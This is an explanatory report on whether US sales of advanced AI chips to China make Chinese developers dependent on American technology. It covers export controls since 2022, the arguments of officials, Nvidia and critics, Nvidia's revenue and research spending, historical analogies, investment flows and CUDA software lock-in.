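# Whether Selling Advanced Chips to China Makes Chinese Firms Depend on US Technology and Investment

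## Advanced chips, US export rules and the argument from dependence

An AI chip is a processor built for the parallel arithmetic that trains and runs artificial intelligence (AI) models; engineers also call it an accelerator or a GPU. American companies design the most powerful ones, and since October 2022 the US government has restricted their sale to China to slow Chinese work on AI. In the summer of 2025 the Trump administration began to relax those restrictions. Several officials and Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, defended the change by arguing that Chinese developers who use American chips will come to depend on American technology, that these developers' money will go to American firms, and that Huawei, the Chinese company with the strongest rival product, will have fewer customers at home. Critics reply that the chips strengthen China's AI industry immediately and that any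 dependence is temporary.

### What the chips do and who makes them

Developers need AI chips for training, which means building a model by passing enormous amounts of data through it, and for inference, which means running the finished model to answer queries. Both take many chips at once, so a company's compute, the total computing power available to it, limits how good a model it can build and how many copies it can run. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a New York think tank, Chris McGuire estimates that the compute used in a leading training run has grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018, doubling about every six months. He thinks chips matter so much because China equals or beats the United States in every other ingredient of AI, from research talent to electricity.

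Two figures matter most in judging a chip. Total processing performance (TPP) measures how many calculations it completes per second, and US export rules use TPP to set their limits. Memory bandwidth measures how much data can move on and off the chip per second. Training needs plenty of both, while inference often depends more on bandwidth. That bandwidth comes from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a fast stacked memory that sits beside the processor. Lennart Heim of the research institute RAND said on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* podcast in August 2025 that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron made HBM. The United States has barred its sale to China since December 2024. A shortage of HBM can limit a chip maker's output even if it has everything else it needs. McGuire cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Huawei could produce as many as 1.5 million dies (bare pieces of silicon)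 in 2025 but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because it lacked memory.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described Nvidia's supply chain in *Jensen Huang*, his April 2026 interview with the company's then chief executive: Nvidia sends a design file to TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer; TSMC makes the processors and packages them with the memory; and other firms in Taiwan assemble the racks. AMD, a smaller American designer, sells competing chips. Huawei designs the Ascend line but has to rely on factories inside China, mainly those of SMIC, the country's leading chip manufacturer, because US controls keep Chinese firms from ordering advanced AI chips from TSMC. Export controls also keep the best production machines from SMIC, which leaves it at the "7-nanometre" generation of manufacturing, last used for an Nvidia AI chip released in 2020. McGuire estimates that the best American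 chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's best, measured by TPP. It is unclear how many Ascend chips SMIC can make, partly because TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024.

Nvidia's customers also get CUDA, the company's software platform for programming its chips, which includes large libraries of ready-made code. *Selling AI Chips Won’t Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, acknowledges that nearly two decades of refinement have given customers a reason to stay with Nvidia. Engineers who switch to another company's chips have to rework their code and learn new tools. Huawei's equivalent platform is CANN.

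Three Nvidia products recur in the dispute. The H20 is a weakened chip that Nvidia designed for China after the United States tightened its limits in 2023. Heim estimated that it calculates at about a seventh of the speed of the H100, an unrestricted Nvidia chip, but Nvidia gave it more memory bandwidth than the H100 because the rules did not limit bandwidth at the time. The H20 is therefore poor for training but very good for inference. The H200 is a full chip of the same generation, called Hopper, with more than six times the H20's processing power. Blackwell is the generation after Hopper, and Trump has declined to let Nvidia sell even a reduced Blackwell chip in China. ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), from a Washington think tank that partly favours the sales, emphasises that the H200 gives China good American chips but not the best.

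### The US rules since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the export rules and decides on licences. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 and its equivalents from a "presumption of denial", under which an exporter should expect a refusal, to "case-by-case review", under which officials weigh each application. The change came with conditions, including a cap on volume.

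The controls also depend on who owns the buying company. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), a law firm's note, reports that exporters have needed a licence since November 2023 to supply Chinese companies' subsidiaries wherever they operate. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* reports that in 2023 BIS also put two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, on its Entity List, so a foundry needs a licence to ship chips to them.

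In 2025 the US government began taking a share of chipmakers' China revenue in return for export licences. It had stopped H20 sales in April by sending letters to the manufacturers, without a new regulation, and Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge on the unsold stock (Gordon 2025, *U.S.-China chip war*, Fortune). By mid-July officials had reversed course. In August Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would pay 15 percent of their China revenue; he had first asked for 20. For the H200 the share rose to 25 percent, according to CFR's *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia’s H200 Chips to China*. Analysts told Gordon that the H20 reversal was part of a trade truce in which Washington wanted Beijing to release rare-earth magnets. The officials who spoke of dependence were therefore also defending a deal that had other motives, so their remarks are weak evidence that anyone in government had thought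 the argument through.

A Chinese company could still rent American chips in a data centre abroad without importing any. In November 2026 BIS (2026) announced a rule on this remote access. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that the rule also rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, a wider scheme. The Biden administration issued that scheme in January 2025, and BIS said in May 2025 that it would not enforce it.

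| Date | What the US government did | Source |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Banned exports to China of AI chips as capable as Nvidia's A100 of 2020, or more so | McGuire |
| October 2023 | Tightened the limits; from 17 November required licences for sales to Chinese-owned firms abroad | ChinaTalk; Crowell & Moring |
| April 2025 | Blocked the H20 | Gordon |
| July–August 2025 | Let H20 sales resume in return for 15 percent of the revenue | Gordon |
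| December 2025 | Announced that Nvidia may sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25 percent of the revenue going to the government | CFR |
| January 2026 | Opened the H200 and its equivalents to case-by-case licensing | BIS |
| November 2026 | Extended the controls to remote access through data centres in third countries | BIS |

### The argument for selling

In mid-July 2025, soon after news of the H20 reversal, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that the United States should sell China enough chips that "their developers get addicted to the American technology stack", meaning the layers of hardware and software on which AI runs. The same week, David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, said that the United States should keep its newest chips from China but compete there and take market share from Huawei (Lowe, 2025, *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China,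 Sacks Says*). A month later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he did not want Huawei's equipment to spread through third countries the way Chinese-built roads and ports have, or the technical standard to become Chinese.

Jensen Huang of Nvidia gave Patel a much fuller version of the argument. He said that half the world's AI developers are in China and that Chinese companies lead in open models, which anyone may download. If those models run best on Huawei's chips, he argued, buyers in the Middle East, Africa and Southeast Asia who adopt the models will want the chips too. He said users stay with computing platforms, citing the x86 and ARM processor families. In his view, American firms that leave China give its chip makers the world's second-largest market to grow in. Huang thinks China already has enough chips and energy to build any model that Americans fear, even without the compute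 that sales would add. He accepts that sales should be limited so that American companies get the best chips, and get them first.

The argument breaks down into five claims, each of which needs certain things to be true.

1. Chinese spending funds American firms. Nvidia and AMD earn money in China that they can put into the next generation of chips. This requires the revenue to be additional. If Nvidia can sell every chip it makes to somebody else, a Chinese order changes the name of the customer and little more.

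2. Software keeps developers on American chips. A laboratory whose code and staff know CUDA will buy Nvidia again. For that to last, moving to Huawei must cost more than Chinese developers will pay even when their own government pushes them to move, and the cost must not fall quickly as Huawei's software improves.

3. Sales starve Chinese chip makers. Every order that goes to Nvidia is one that Huawei loses, along with the income and experience it would have brought. ITIF argues the converse, that the American ban had been achieving what China wanted. The claim holds only if Huawei is short of customers. If it is short of factory capacity or memory, it will sell whatever it can make. Beijing must also let the American chips in.

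4. The resulting dependence gives Washington power. "Addicted" implies as much, though Lutnick's remark does not mention anything that Washington would ask for. The technology analyst Ben Thompson has offered a more definite version, which the ChinaTalk panel discussed: as long as China relies on chips from TSMC, Beijing has one more reason not to attack Taiwan. Here a cut-off would have to hurt badly, and for longer than Beijing could wait it out. Washington would also have to be willing to carry out the threat.

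5. These gains outweigh the compute handed over. That is a comparison, and it needs an estimate of both sides.

The harm to Huawei and the amount of compute China gains both depend on displacement, the number of Chinese-made chips that go unsold for each US chip sold in China. If a US chip provides one unit of compute, a Chinese chip provides *c* units, and displacement is *d*, each sale adds 1 − *cd* units to China's total. McGuire reports a finding by researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, that Huawei's Ascend 910C performs about 60 percent as well as the H100, a close relative of the H200, so *c* is roughly 0.6. Each sale then adds a full unit if it displaces no Chinese chips and 0.4 units if it displaces one. The gain disappears only when each US chip displaces about 1.7 Chinese ones.

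Huang told Patel that Chinese users make up for Huawei's weaker chips by using "twice as many". If that is right, and if Huawei could meet all that demand, each US chip sold would displace about two Huawei chips, and sales would slow Huawei down without adding to China's compute. McGuire thinks that Huawei cannot make nearly enough chips to meet Chinese demand. If so, displacement would be close to zero, because Huawei would sell its whole output anyway and China would have both sets of chips. The claim that sales slow Huawei and the claim that they add no compute therefore tend to be true or false together.

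### The case against

Between them, CNAS, McGuire and two colleagues at CFR, Patel, and Dario Amodei (chief executive of the AI company Anthropic) dispute all five claims. Their case also depends on certain conditions.

1. On money, McGuire observes that Nvidia can barely keep up with American demand, from which it follows that Chinese orders would mostly replace other orders. He adds that Chinese cloud companies with enough chips could build data centres around the world and take business from American ones. The objection weakens if supply catches up with demand and Nvidia has chips to spare.

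2. On software, CNAS points to American laboratories. Anthropic first trained its models on Nvidia chips and has since moved most of its work to Amazon's and Google's; Google trains its Gemini models on processors of its own. Neither had a government telling it to leave Nvidia, as Chinese laboratories do. But both had a strong alternative to go to, and the comparison carries over only as far as Huawei can offer one.

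3. On starving Huawei, CNAS expects Beijing to go on paying for a domestic chip industry whatever Nvidia sells. Zongyuan Zoe Liu, one of the CFR contributors, writes that China buys foreign technology in order to learn from it, with self-sufficiency as the goal. Heim noted that the big Chinese cloud companies buy Ascend chips alongside Nvidia's because they do not know when Washington will cut them off. This assumes that state money and hedging can stand in for the orders Huawei loses.

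4. On power, CNAS compares a chip to a generator. A utility can raise its prices or switch off the supply, but the maker of a generator has no say over it once the customer has it running. Liu thinks the reversals of policy have themselves cost Washington influence, since Beijing has learned that the United States will back down. Chris Miller, the historian of the chip industry, doubted the Taiwan version on the ground that most advanced chips going from Taiwan to China are for phones and personal computers. For these objections to succeed, the chips China already owns must last until its own industry can replace them.

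5. On compute, McGuire calculates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce in a year for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Patel pressed Huang with the case of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. Because an American company got there first, he argued, others had time to repair their systems, and more compute in China would have shortened that time. Patel also quoted Amodei as likening the sales to Boeing boasting that it had made the casings for North Korea's nuclear missiles. Huang called the comparison lunacy. The objection depends on the next few years mattering more than the long run, and on compute being what holds Chinese developers back.

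Companies on both sides have a financial interest in the outcome. Nvidia profits from sales to China, and Anthropic competes with the laboratories that would use the chips. Huang complained to Patel that the controls sacrifice a whole layer of the industry for the benefit of one company. The two sides also agree on some points. Miller remarked that both want the United States to lead in AI but differ over how to get there. Huang and Sacks would hold back the newest chips, and Heim, who opposes the sales, considers quantity the main issue and sees a few thousand H20s as a very different matter from a million.

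### Market share, dependence, lock-in and leverage

People on both sides use words like "hooked" for several different conditions, which a hypothetical case helps to separate. A Chinese laboratory buys nine of every ten AI chips from Nvidia, so Nvidia has a 90 percent market share there. When the sales stop, the laboratory buys from Huawei, rents some computing power and redesigns its models to need less of it. It still gets 20 percent less done over the next two years than it would have with Nvidia's chips.

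The laboratory's dependence is the 20 percent loss that remains after it has adjusted as well as it can. Suppose 5 of the 20 points come from rewriting CUDA code. This part is lock-in, the loss from changing supplier, and it fades as the engineers finish the job. The other 15 points arise because Huawei's chips are slower and harder to get, and they last as long as that remains true. Leverage is the ability to change what the buyer does by threatening to stop supply. If Washington demands that the laboratory drop its military customers, and Beijing would rather accept the 20 percent loss, Washington has no leverage on that point, despite the 90 percent share.

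Nvidia's market share in China can also fall without Chinese developers needing its chips any less. Nvidia has said that its share there fell from 95 percent to 50 percent under the export controls. Jordan Schneider, host of ChinaTalk, pointed out that the market may have shrunk at the same time, in which case Huawei could hold half of it without selling many more chips than before.

Patel reminded Huang that Tesla and Apple had sold many cars and phones in China without stopping Chinese rivals from overtaking them. Huang answered that drivers can change brands overnight but software developers cannot. This addresses lock-in but not leverage. Huang also maintains that China has plenty of chips without Nvidia. If so, a cut-off would do China little harm, and threatening one would give Washington little leverage. If McGuire is right that China is badly short of compute, the threat has more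 force, but each chip sold then adds more to what China can do.

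## How Chinese purchases fund US chip companies

Only a small part of the money from a Chinese order for Nvidia chips goes to American research. Of every $100 of revenue in the three months to 26 July 2026, about $25 covered the cost of the products, much of it owed to factories and memory makers in Taiwan and South Korea (Nvidia 2026). Of the remaining $75, the gross margin, Nvidia spent $7.33 on research and development and $1.41 on sales and administration, which left about $66 of operating profit. In the same three months it returned about $26 billion to shareholders through dividends and share purchases, nearly four times the $7.05 billion it spent on research and development. Its gross margin was almost unchanged in the following quarter, at 74.8 percent.

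Nvidia spent 14 percent of its revenue on research in the fiscal year that ended in January 2024 and under 9 percent in the year that ended in January 2026, according to *NVIDIA Corporation — Consolidated Financial Statements*. Its research budget more than doubled over that time, from $8.7 billion to $18.5 billion, but revenue grew much faster.

### China's share of Nvidia's revenue

Nvidia's filings give its revenue from China, including Hong Kong:

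| Period | Total revenue | Revenue from China | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2022 | $26.9 billion | $7.1 billion | 26% |
| Year to January 2023 | $27.0 billion | $5.8 billion | 21% |
| Year to January 2024 | $60.9 billion | $10.3 billion | 17% |
| Year to January 2025 | $130.5 billion | $17.1 billion | 13% |
| Nine months to October 2025 | $147.8 billion | $11.3 billion | 8% |
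| Three months to October 2026 | $115.8 billion | $2.4 billion (licensed Hopper chips only) | 2% |

The last row covers less than the others, which include gaming graphics cards and everything else Nvidia sells. The earlier figures are also based on billing addresses, so they miss orders that a Chinese company places through an office in Singapore. Even so, the figures are good enough to show that China's share of Nvidia's revenue halved between January 2022 and January 2025, mainly because sales elsewhere grew much faster. Revenue from China still more than doubled, mostly under export controls.

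Nvidia increased its research spending after suddenly losing Chinese orders for its H20 chip, from $4.0 billion in the quarter to April 2025 to $4.3 billion in the next. It booked a $4.5 billion charge for the first of those quarters, according to a footnote in its accounts. That was less than the $5.5 billion it first expected, but more than it spent on research that quarter, and it pulled the quarter's gross margin down to about 61 percent. One episode during a boom can't settle whether Nvidia's research depends on Chinese income, but a company that relied on that income would have had strong reason to cut research spending that summer.

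### What $2.4 billion buys

In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper-generation products to Chinese customers. The H200 accounts for an undisclosed part of that sum (Financial Express, 2026). Nvidia has since stopped the shipments.

Nvidia spent 7.33 percent of its revenue on research in the July quarter. At that rate, the quarter's licensed sales to China would fund about $176 million of research. Nvidia was spending around $78 million a day on research at the time, so this would cover a little over two days.

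Even that estimate is probably too high, because Nvidia's research spending grows more slowly than its revenue. Between the July quarters of 2025 and 2026, its revenue rose by $49.5 billion and its quarterly research spending by $2.8 billion, or 5.6 cents for each additional dollar. At that rate the Chinese sales pay for $134 million of research. Nothing in Nvidia's accounts suggests that it puts all the gross profit from these chips into research, which at its average margin would be about $1.8 billion, a quarter of its research budget for the July quarter. It already has far more cash than it spends on research, and it raised $25 billion more by borrowing in that quarter.

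The case for the sales looks stronger if Nvidia can reach its full potential market in China. Huang told investors in August 2025 that China could be worth about $50 billion to Nvidia that year if the company could offer competitive products there. At 7.33 percent of revenue, that would support $3.7 billion of research a year, about 13 percent of what Nvidia now spends. Other American chip designers have less financial room to absorb lost sales. AMD put about a quarter of its 2024 revenue into research, so a dollar of Chinese sales supports more than three times as much research at AMD as at Nvidia.

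Washington collects its 25 percent of H200 sales as a tariff when the chips pass through the United States on their way to China. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so an import tariff is the safer way to collect the money. A tariff on the full $2.4 billion of sales would bring in $600 million, more than three times the research that the same sales would fund. That would cover roughly 45 minutes of federal spending, which runs at about $7 trillion a year. The earlier deal for 15 percent of H20 sales produced almost nothing, because Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter after Trump confirmed the deal. How much of the tariff Chinese buyers pay depends on how far Nvidia can raise its prices, and the rest comes out of the margin that is supposed to fund American research.

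### When factories set the limit

These sums hold only if the Chinese revenue adds to Nvidia's other sales, which requires Nvidia to have chips to spare. Its statements suggest that it has none. Colette Kress, its finance chief, who also became interim chief executive when Huang left in November 2026, told investors that month that demand still exceeded supply, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). (Vera Rubin is the chip generation after Blackwell.) Nvidia's commitments to buy components and factory capacity rose from $119 billion in April to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October, with multiyear memory contracts accounting for most of the latest rise. Nvidia also raised its forecast of revenue growth for the next fiscal year from about 70 percent to 75 percent, partly because it expected to secure more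 manufacturing capacity. This suggests that limited capacity was at least part of what had held the forecast down.

The day before the call, BIS had issued its rule on remote access, which threatened Nvidia's income from foreign data centres with Chinese customers. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the new rules might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year. Kress said they would not affect total revenue because of the backlog of orders for chips such as Vera Rubin, according to The Vanguard USA (2026), citing TechCrunch.

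She had a reason to say this, since she was reassuring shareholders. But her statement also weakens the case Nvidia has spent years making in Washington, and companies do not usually volunteer evidence against their own lobbying. Nvidia's forecast supports her statement. The company expects revenue of about $130 billion for the quarter to January 2027 and assumes no data-centre compute revenue from China, according to the copy of its outlook in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026). That quarter is a week longer than the previous one, but revenue per week would still rise by about 4 percent even as those Chinese sales fell to zero.

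Although the H200 is an old design, it competes with Nvidia's newer chips for manufacturing capacity, so the revenue from Chinese purchases may not all be extra. The competition with Blackwell is direct. TSMC makes both chips on closely related versions of the same manufacturing process, and both use the same generation of HBM, called HBM3E. Sales of Blackwell Ultra, an improved Blackwell, were still growing in the autumn of 2026. Vera Rubin uses a newer process and newer memory, HBM4, but the H200 still competes with it indirectly because the same three memory companies decide how much of their plant to give to each generation. It's hard to say whether Nvidia earns more from a given wafer as H200s or as Blackwells, because it does not publish margins by product.

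Regulators seem to have anticipated this problem in the January 2026 licensing rule. According to Financial Express, exports to China must not reduce the production capacity available to American customers, and shipments may not exceed half the quantity the exporter sells in the United States. Taken literally, the first condition is hard to reconcile with Kress's account of demand. If Americans want more chips than Nvidia can make, Nvidia can meet the condition only by selling China H200s that no American customer would have bought, or H200s that would otherwise have gone to buyers in other countries. Sales diverted from those buyers would add nothing to Nvidia's income.

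Losing Chinese buyers hurts sellers more when the chips have already been made. Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China, and their owners will lose money if they can't find another buyer. The H20 was an extreme example because Nvidia had designed it for China alone. Even so, within months Nvidia sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China, which let it recover $180 million of its H20 charge.

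The other qualification is that suppliers build more when customers promise to buy more, so steady Chinese demand could, over several years, lead to factories that would not otherwise exist, and the revenue from them would be additional. For that to happen, Nvidia must be willing to sign contracts years ahead on the strength of Chinese orders. Yet it leaves Chinese data-centre sales out of its forecast for the next three months, which suggests it does not see them as income it can plan around.

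The backlog may not last, either, because some of it depends on Nvidia's own financial backing. Tom's Hardware reports that the company has guaranteed up to $118 billion of other firms' obligations, including $105 billion for a data-centre campus in Ohio that will serve OpenAI. If AI spending fell sharply, Nvidia would have both idle capacity and losses on its guarantees, and a Chinese order would add revenue without displacing another sale. The capacity objection is therefore strong for 2026 and probably for 2027, but it would carry little weight in a slump.

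### What controls have done to other US firms

Most companies that lose Chinese customers do not have other buyers waiting to replace them. In a staff report for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and colleagues (2024) used supply-chain records to identify American firms whose Chinese customers had come under US export controls, and compared those suppliers with other firms. The affected suppliers tended to drop Chinese customers, including some that Washington had not targeted, and the economists found no evidence that new relationships at home or in friendly countries made up for the loss. The suppliers' shares fell, reducing their combined market value by $130 billion, and their profitability, bank borrowing and employment also declined.

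This study is the best evidence that export controls hurt American companies, and it contradicts the idea that they can always replace lost Chinese sales. Its findings don't carry over easily to Nvidia's position in 2026. The study covers firms in many industries, most of which could have produced more if demand had been higher, and it measures market value and profits, which may fall a long way before a company cuts research spending.

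The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, studied innovation directly in about thirty firms and found no harm from the chip controls. The two results are compatible because companies protect research when income drops. Cutting it would mean losing engineers they will need later, so shareholders and other staff bear the loss instead. But the sample was small, and the AI boom lifted many of the firms just as the controls arrived, so the study could have missed a modest effect. Its finding is stronger evidence against a collapse in American chip research than against slower growth.

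A newer ITIF report, published in late 2025, models a complete break in chip sales to China. It estimates that American firms would lose about $77 billion of sales in the first year, cut research by about $14 billion, or 24 percent, and employ some 80,000 fewer people. The research cut equals around 18 cents per dollar of lost sales. That is a fair rate for the industry as a whole but much too high for AI chips, because Nvidia spends a far smaller share of its revenue on research. The estimate also covers ordinary processors, phone chips and similar products, which US rules mostly let Chinese companies buy. The H200 dispute concerns only a small part of that trade.

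Boston Consulting Group forecast in 2020 that a complete ban on sales to Chinese customers would cause American chip companies to lose 37 percent of their revenue and 18 percentage points of world market share within a few years. Washington never imposed that ban, so the forecast can't be properly tested. Nvidia, however, went from earning a quarter of its revenue in China to earning about a fiftieth of its revenue from licensed chips there, and it is now several times larger.

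### Satellites and telephone networks

People who warn about lost markets often point to commercial satellites. In the 1990s American companies launched satellites on cheap Chinese rockets, and after some launches failed, two of the companies helped Chinese engineers find out why. Congress responded by moving satellites to the State Department's munitions list. From 1999, manufacturers needed a weapons licence to sell a communications satellite to almost any foreign customer, even in allied countries, or to discuss its technical details with them.

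European companies took advantage. The Franco-Italian manufacturer that became Thales Alenia Space sold satellites that it advertised as free of American parts covered by the rules, and Chinese rockets launched them. According to figures the American industry used in its lobbying, the US share of the market fell from about three quarters in the 1990s to about a quarter by the mid-2000s. A 2007 government survey found a more modest loss of roughly $600 million a year in foreign sales between 2003 and 2006. Some of the decline came from the telecoms crash of 2000, which had already cut demand for satellites. Still, Congress came to think it had gone too far, and a law of early 2013 allowed most commercial satellites to return to the Commerce Department's list, though not for sale to China.

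The satellite case is a good reason not to extend chip licensing to allies, who might then buy from other suppliers. It is a much weaker guide to what happens when Nvidia loses Chinese orders, at least while no company outside the reach of US rules can make an equivalent chip. The satellite rules deterred customers in every country, and European factories could already build a comparable product. The chip controls target China, with some spillover to other countries, and Chinese chip makers are far behind. Satellite makers also didn't have years of unfilled orders to fall back on.

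Huang has made a different comparison, claiming that the United States lost its telecom equipment industry because of policy. The industry did disappear, and no American company now competes with Huawei, Nokia and Ericsson across the whole range of mobile network equipment. AT&T spun off its manufacturing arm as Lucent in 1996. Lucent's revenue fell from about $38 billion in 1999 to less than a quarter of that in 2003, partly because it had sold or spun off divisions. It merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006, and Nokia of Finland later bought the combined firm. Motorola sold its network business to a Nokia joint venture.

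Policy contributed to Lucent's decline. Robert Atkinson of ITIF argued in his 2020 essay *Who Lost Lucent?* that Washington broke up AT&T without considering what would happen to its equipment business, then did little while other governments backed their own champions. Lucent also hurt itself by lending customers money to buy its equipment, and it lost both the loans and the orders when the telephone start-ups of the 1990s went bankrupt. None of these causes involved export controls. Lucent and Motorola sold in China throughout the 1990s, and Motorola was among the largest foreign investors there, but Huawei grew up in the same market and still passed them.

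The telecom case fits poorly with the argument it is meant to support, because it suggests that operating in China did not protect American suppliers from a determined Chinese rival. If it holds a warning for Nvidia, the warning is about lending to customers, since Nvidia's guarantees look a little like Lucent's loans.

### Chinese stakes in American companies

Besides buying chips, Chinese companies and funds can also buy stakes in American technology firms, though this kind of investment has mostly stopped.

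The US government has closed off much Chinese investment in American chip companies. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a Treasury-led group of government departments, reviews foreign purchases for national security risks, and the president can block a deal on its advice. In 2017, Trump stopped a Chinese-backed fund from buying Lattice Semiconductor, a small American chip designer, for $1.3 billion. A 2018 law extended the committee's reviews from takeovers to certain minority stakes in companies with critical technology, such as stakes that come with a board seat or access to technical information. In a February 2025 memorandum, Trump directed the committee to further restrict investors linked to China in fields that include AI and semiconductors. A Chinese investor can still buy a few listed Nvidia shares, but buying an influential stake in an American AI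 chip company is close to impossible.

Beijing's rules allow such deals, though Chinese companies need to register investments abroad or get approval for them. Guidance from 2017 encourages investment in advanced technology and discourages spending on property, hotels and football clubs. The main obstacle on the Chinese side has been Beijing's general control on moving money out of the country, which it tightened in late 2016.

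Chinese direct investment in the United States, across all industries, peaked at about $46 billion in 2016, according to the Rhodium Group, a research firm that tracks these flows. It fell to about $5 billion by 2018 and has not come near that peak since. Nvidia alone spent $42.4 billion on shares in other companies in the six months to July 2026, almost as much as China's total US investment in 2016.

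Investment flows this small give neither government much leverage. American technology firms have plenty of other investors, so they would lose little if the remaining Chinese ones left. Chinese shareholders are more exposed because their assets are subject to American law. Tencent, the owner of WeChat, has a large minority stake in the video-game company Epic Games, and in 2024 it gave up its right to appoint directors there after the US Justice Department raised antitrust concerns. The same year, Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or have the app banned. ByteDance fought the law for months and Beijing objected, which suggests that even a threat to a very valuable asset produces only slow and partial compliance.

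American investment in China would more naturally create dependence, because a start-up that relies on American venture capital could lose it. But since January 2025, US Treasury rules have barred Americans from financing some Chinese companies that work on advanced chips and AI, and required them to report other investments. The US government has therefore been reducing financial ties with China while some of its officials have praised technological ties.

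## How software ties Chinese developers to Nvidia chips

The technological tie that Lutnick and Huang had in mind is mostly software, and its strength depends on how much work a laboratory would have to redo to switch to another company's chips.

### What a developer has to redo

Engineers write most AI models in PyTorch, a free framework that began at Facebook. When a line of PyTorch multiplies two large tables of numbers, PyTorch starts a kernel, a small program that runs on the chip and splits the multiplication among thousands of parallel threads. Nvidia's libraries, such as cuBLAS for matrix arithmetic, provide kernels for common operations, and engineers can write their own with CUDA.

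PyTorch code is the easiest part to move to Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei publishes an adapter that connects the two, and if its CANN software has a good kernel for every operation in a model, an engineer can run the model after changing a few lines. Models rarely meet that condition, because laboratories compete partly by inventing new operations, and a new operation may have no fast Ascend kernel until somebody writes one.

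Kernels take more work because a fast kernel is designed for one particular chip. Its author chooses how much data to load at a time and how to divide the work to fit that chip's memory and processing units. Ascend chips have separate units for matrix arithmetic and for other calculations, so a translated Nvidia kernel will usually run slowly and engineers have to design a new one. Huang told Patel that when Nvidia's engineers tune a laboratory's software, they often double its speed. A laboratory that switches to Ascend loses those gains and needs engineers who know Ascend equally well to recover them.

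DeepSeek tied itself to Nvidia especially closely. It trained its V3 model in 2024 on the H800, a chip Nvidia had designed with slower links to other chips to satisfy US rules. To make up for the slower links, DeepSeek's engineers wrote some of their code in PTX, a language one level below CUDA, and reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for traffic between servers. That code would be no use on an Ascend chip, though engineers who can write it are better placed than most to write an Ascend version.

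Thousands of chips train a large model together and exchange results constantly. Nvidia's library for this traffic is NCCL and Huawei's is HCCL. Engineers can swap one library for the other fairly easily, but they also have to reconsider how they divide the model among the chips, because the division depends on which chips have fast links between them. Nvidia joins 72 Blackwell chips into one tightly connected machine, while Huawei joins 384 Ascend chips.

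Debugging is also faster on CUDA. Huang's best point about the platform may be that when a program fails, the engineer can assume the mistake is in the program, because so many people have already tested everything underneath it. On a younger platform, the fault may also lie in the kernel library, the compiler or the chip, so finding it takes longer.

Companies also need staff who can do all this. Wu, Denain and Ho (2026), in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, examined vacancies at six Chinese AI companies for the research group Epoch AI. ByteDance wanted someone to speed up its inference system with CUDA. In another posting, it gave priority to people who had optimised software for Ascend or for Cambricon, a smaller Chinese chip maker. ByteDance was evidently hiring for skills with Chinese chips while it still relied on CUDA.

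### Why finished models move more easily

Running a finished model takes a small, fixed set of operations. Engineers can port those to another chip, compare the answers with those from the Nvidia version, and accept small differences. Each copy of the model works independently, so a failed chip interrupts only some queries.

DeepSeek trains its models in FP8, a number format that saves memory by using only eight bits for each value, but Huawei's Ascend 910C chip has no hardware support for FP8. The industry analyst Cunningham (2026) explains in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that DeepSeek converts the finished model to eight-bit whole numbers, which the 910C can handle. According to SemiAnalysis, the Beijing laboratory Zhipu, also called Z.ai, reports that its GLM-5 model runs on chips from seven Chinese makers as well as Nvidia's. GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters, the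 adjustable numbers that make up a model.

Training is much less forgiving than running a finished model. At each step the chips calculate how every parameter should change, and they must share the results before any can continue, so one slow or faulty chip can hold up thousands of others. Small arithmetic errors that would hardly affect a single answer can build up over weeks until the model stops learning. Researchers also keep changing the design, so a kernel may be useless two months after it is finished. Cunningham thinks the final training run may account for a fifth or less of the compute a laboratory uses to develop a model. Most of the rest goes on experiments, and a laboratory that ports only the final run still needs Nvidia chips for those.

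Post-training, the work that follows the main training run (pre-training), involves both training and inference. Much of it consists of having the model generate large numbers of answers and scoring them, which is inference. A laboratory can therefore move a good part of post-training to domestic chips while keeping pre-training on Nvidia's.

### When leaving pays

A company thinking of leaving Nvidia can set the one-off cost of porting its software against what it stands to gain. Let c_U and c_D be the cost of a unit of useful work on American and on domestic chips, counting electricity and the extra chips that a slower design requires. Q is the amount of work the company plans for the next few years and S is the cost of porting. L is what the company would lose if the supply of American chips stopped before it had ported, and π is the probability that this happens. The company does better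 to switch than to stay when

(c_U − c_D)Q + πL > S

The first term is the saving on chips, which is negative as long as domestic chips cost more per unit of work. The second is the loss the company can expect to avoid. S represents lock-in.

Q and L both grow with the size of the company. S grows much more slowly, because a team only has to rewrite a kernel once, whether it runs on a thousand chips or a hundred thousand. The largest laboratories are therefore the least locked in to Nvidia. This weakens the argument that selling chips to China keeps its firms dependent, because those laboratories build the Chinese models that worry Washington most.

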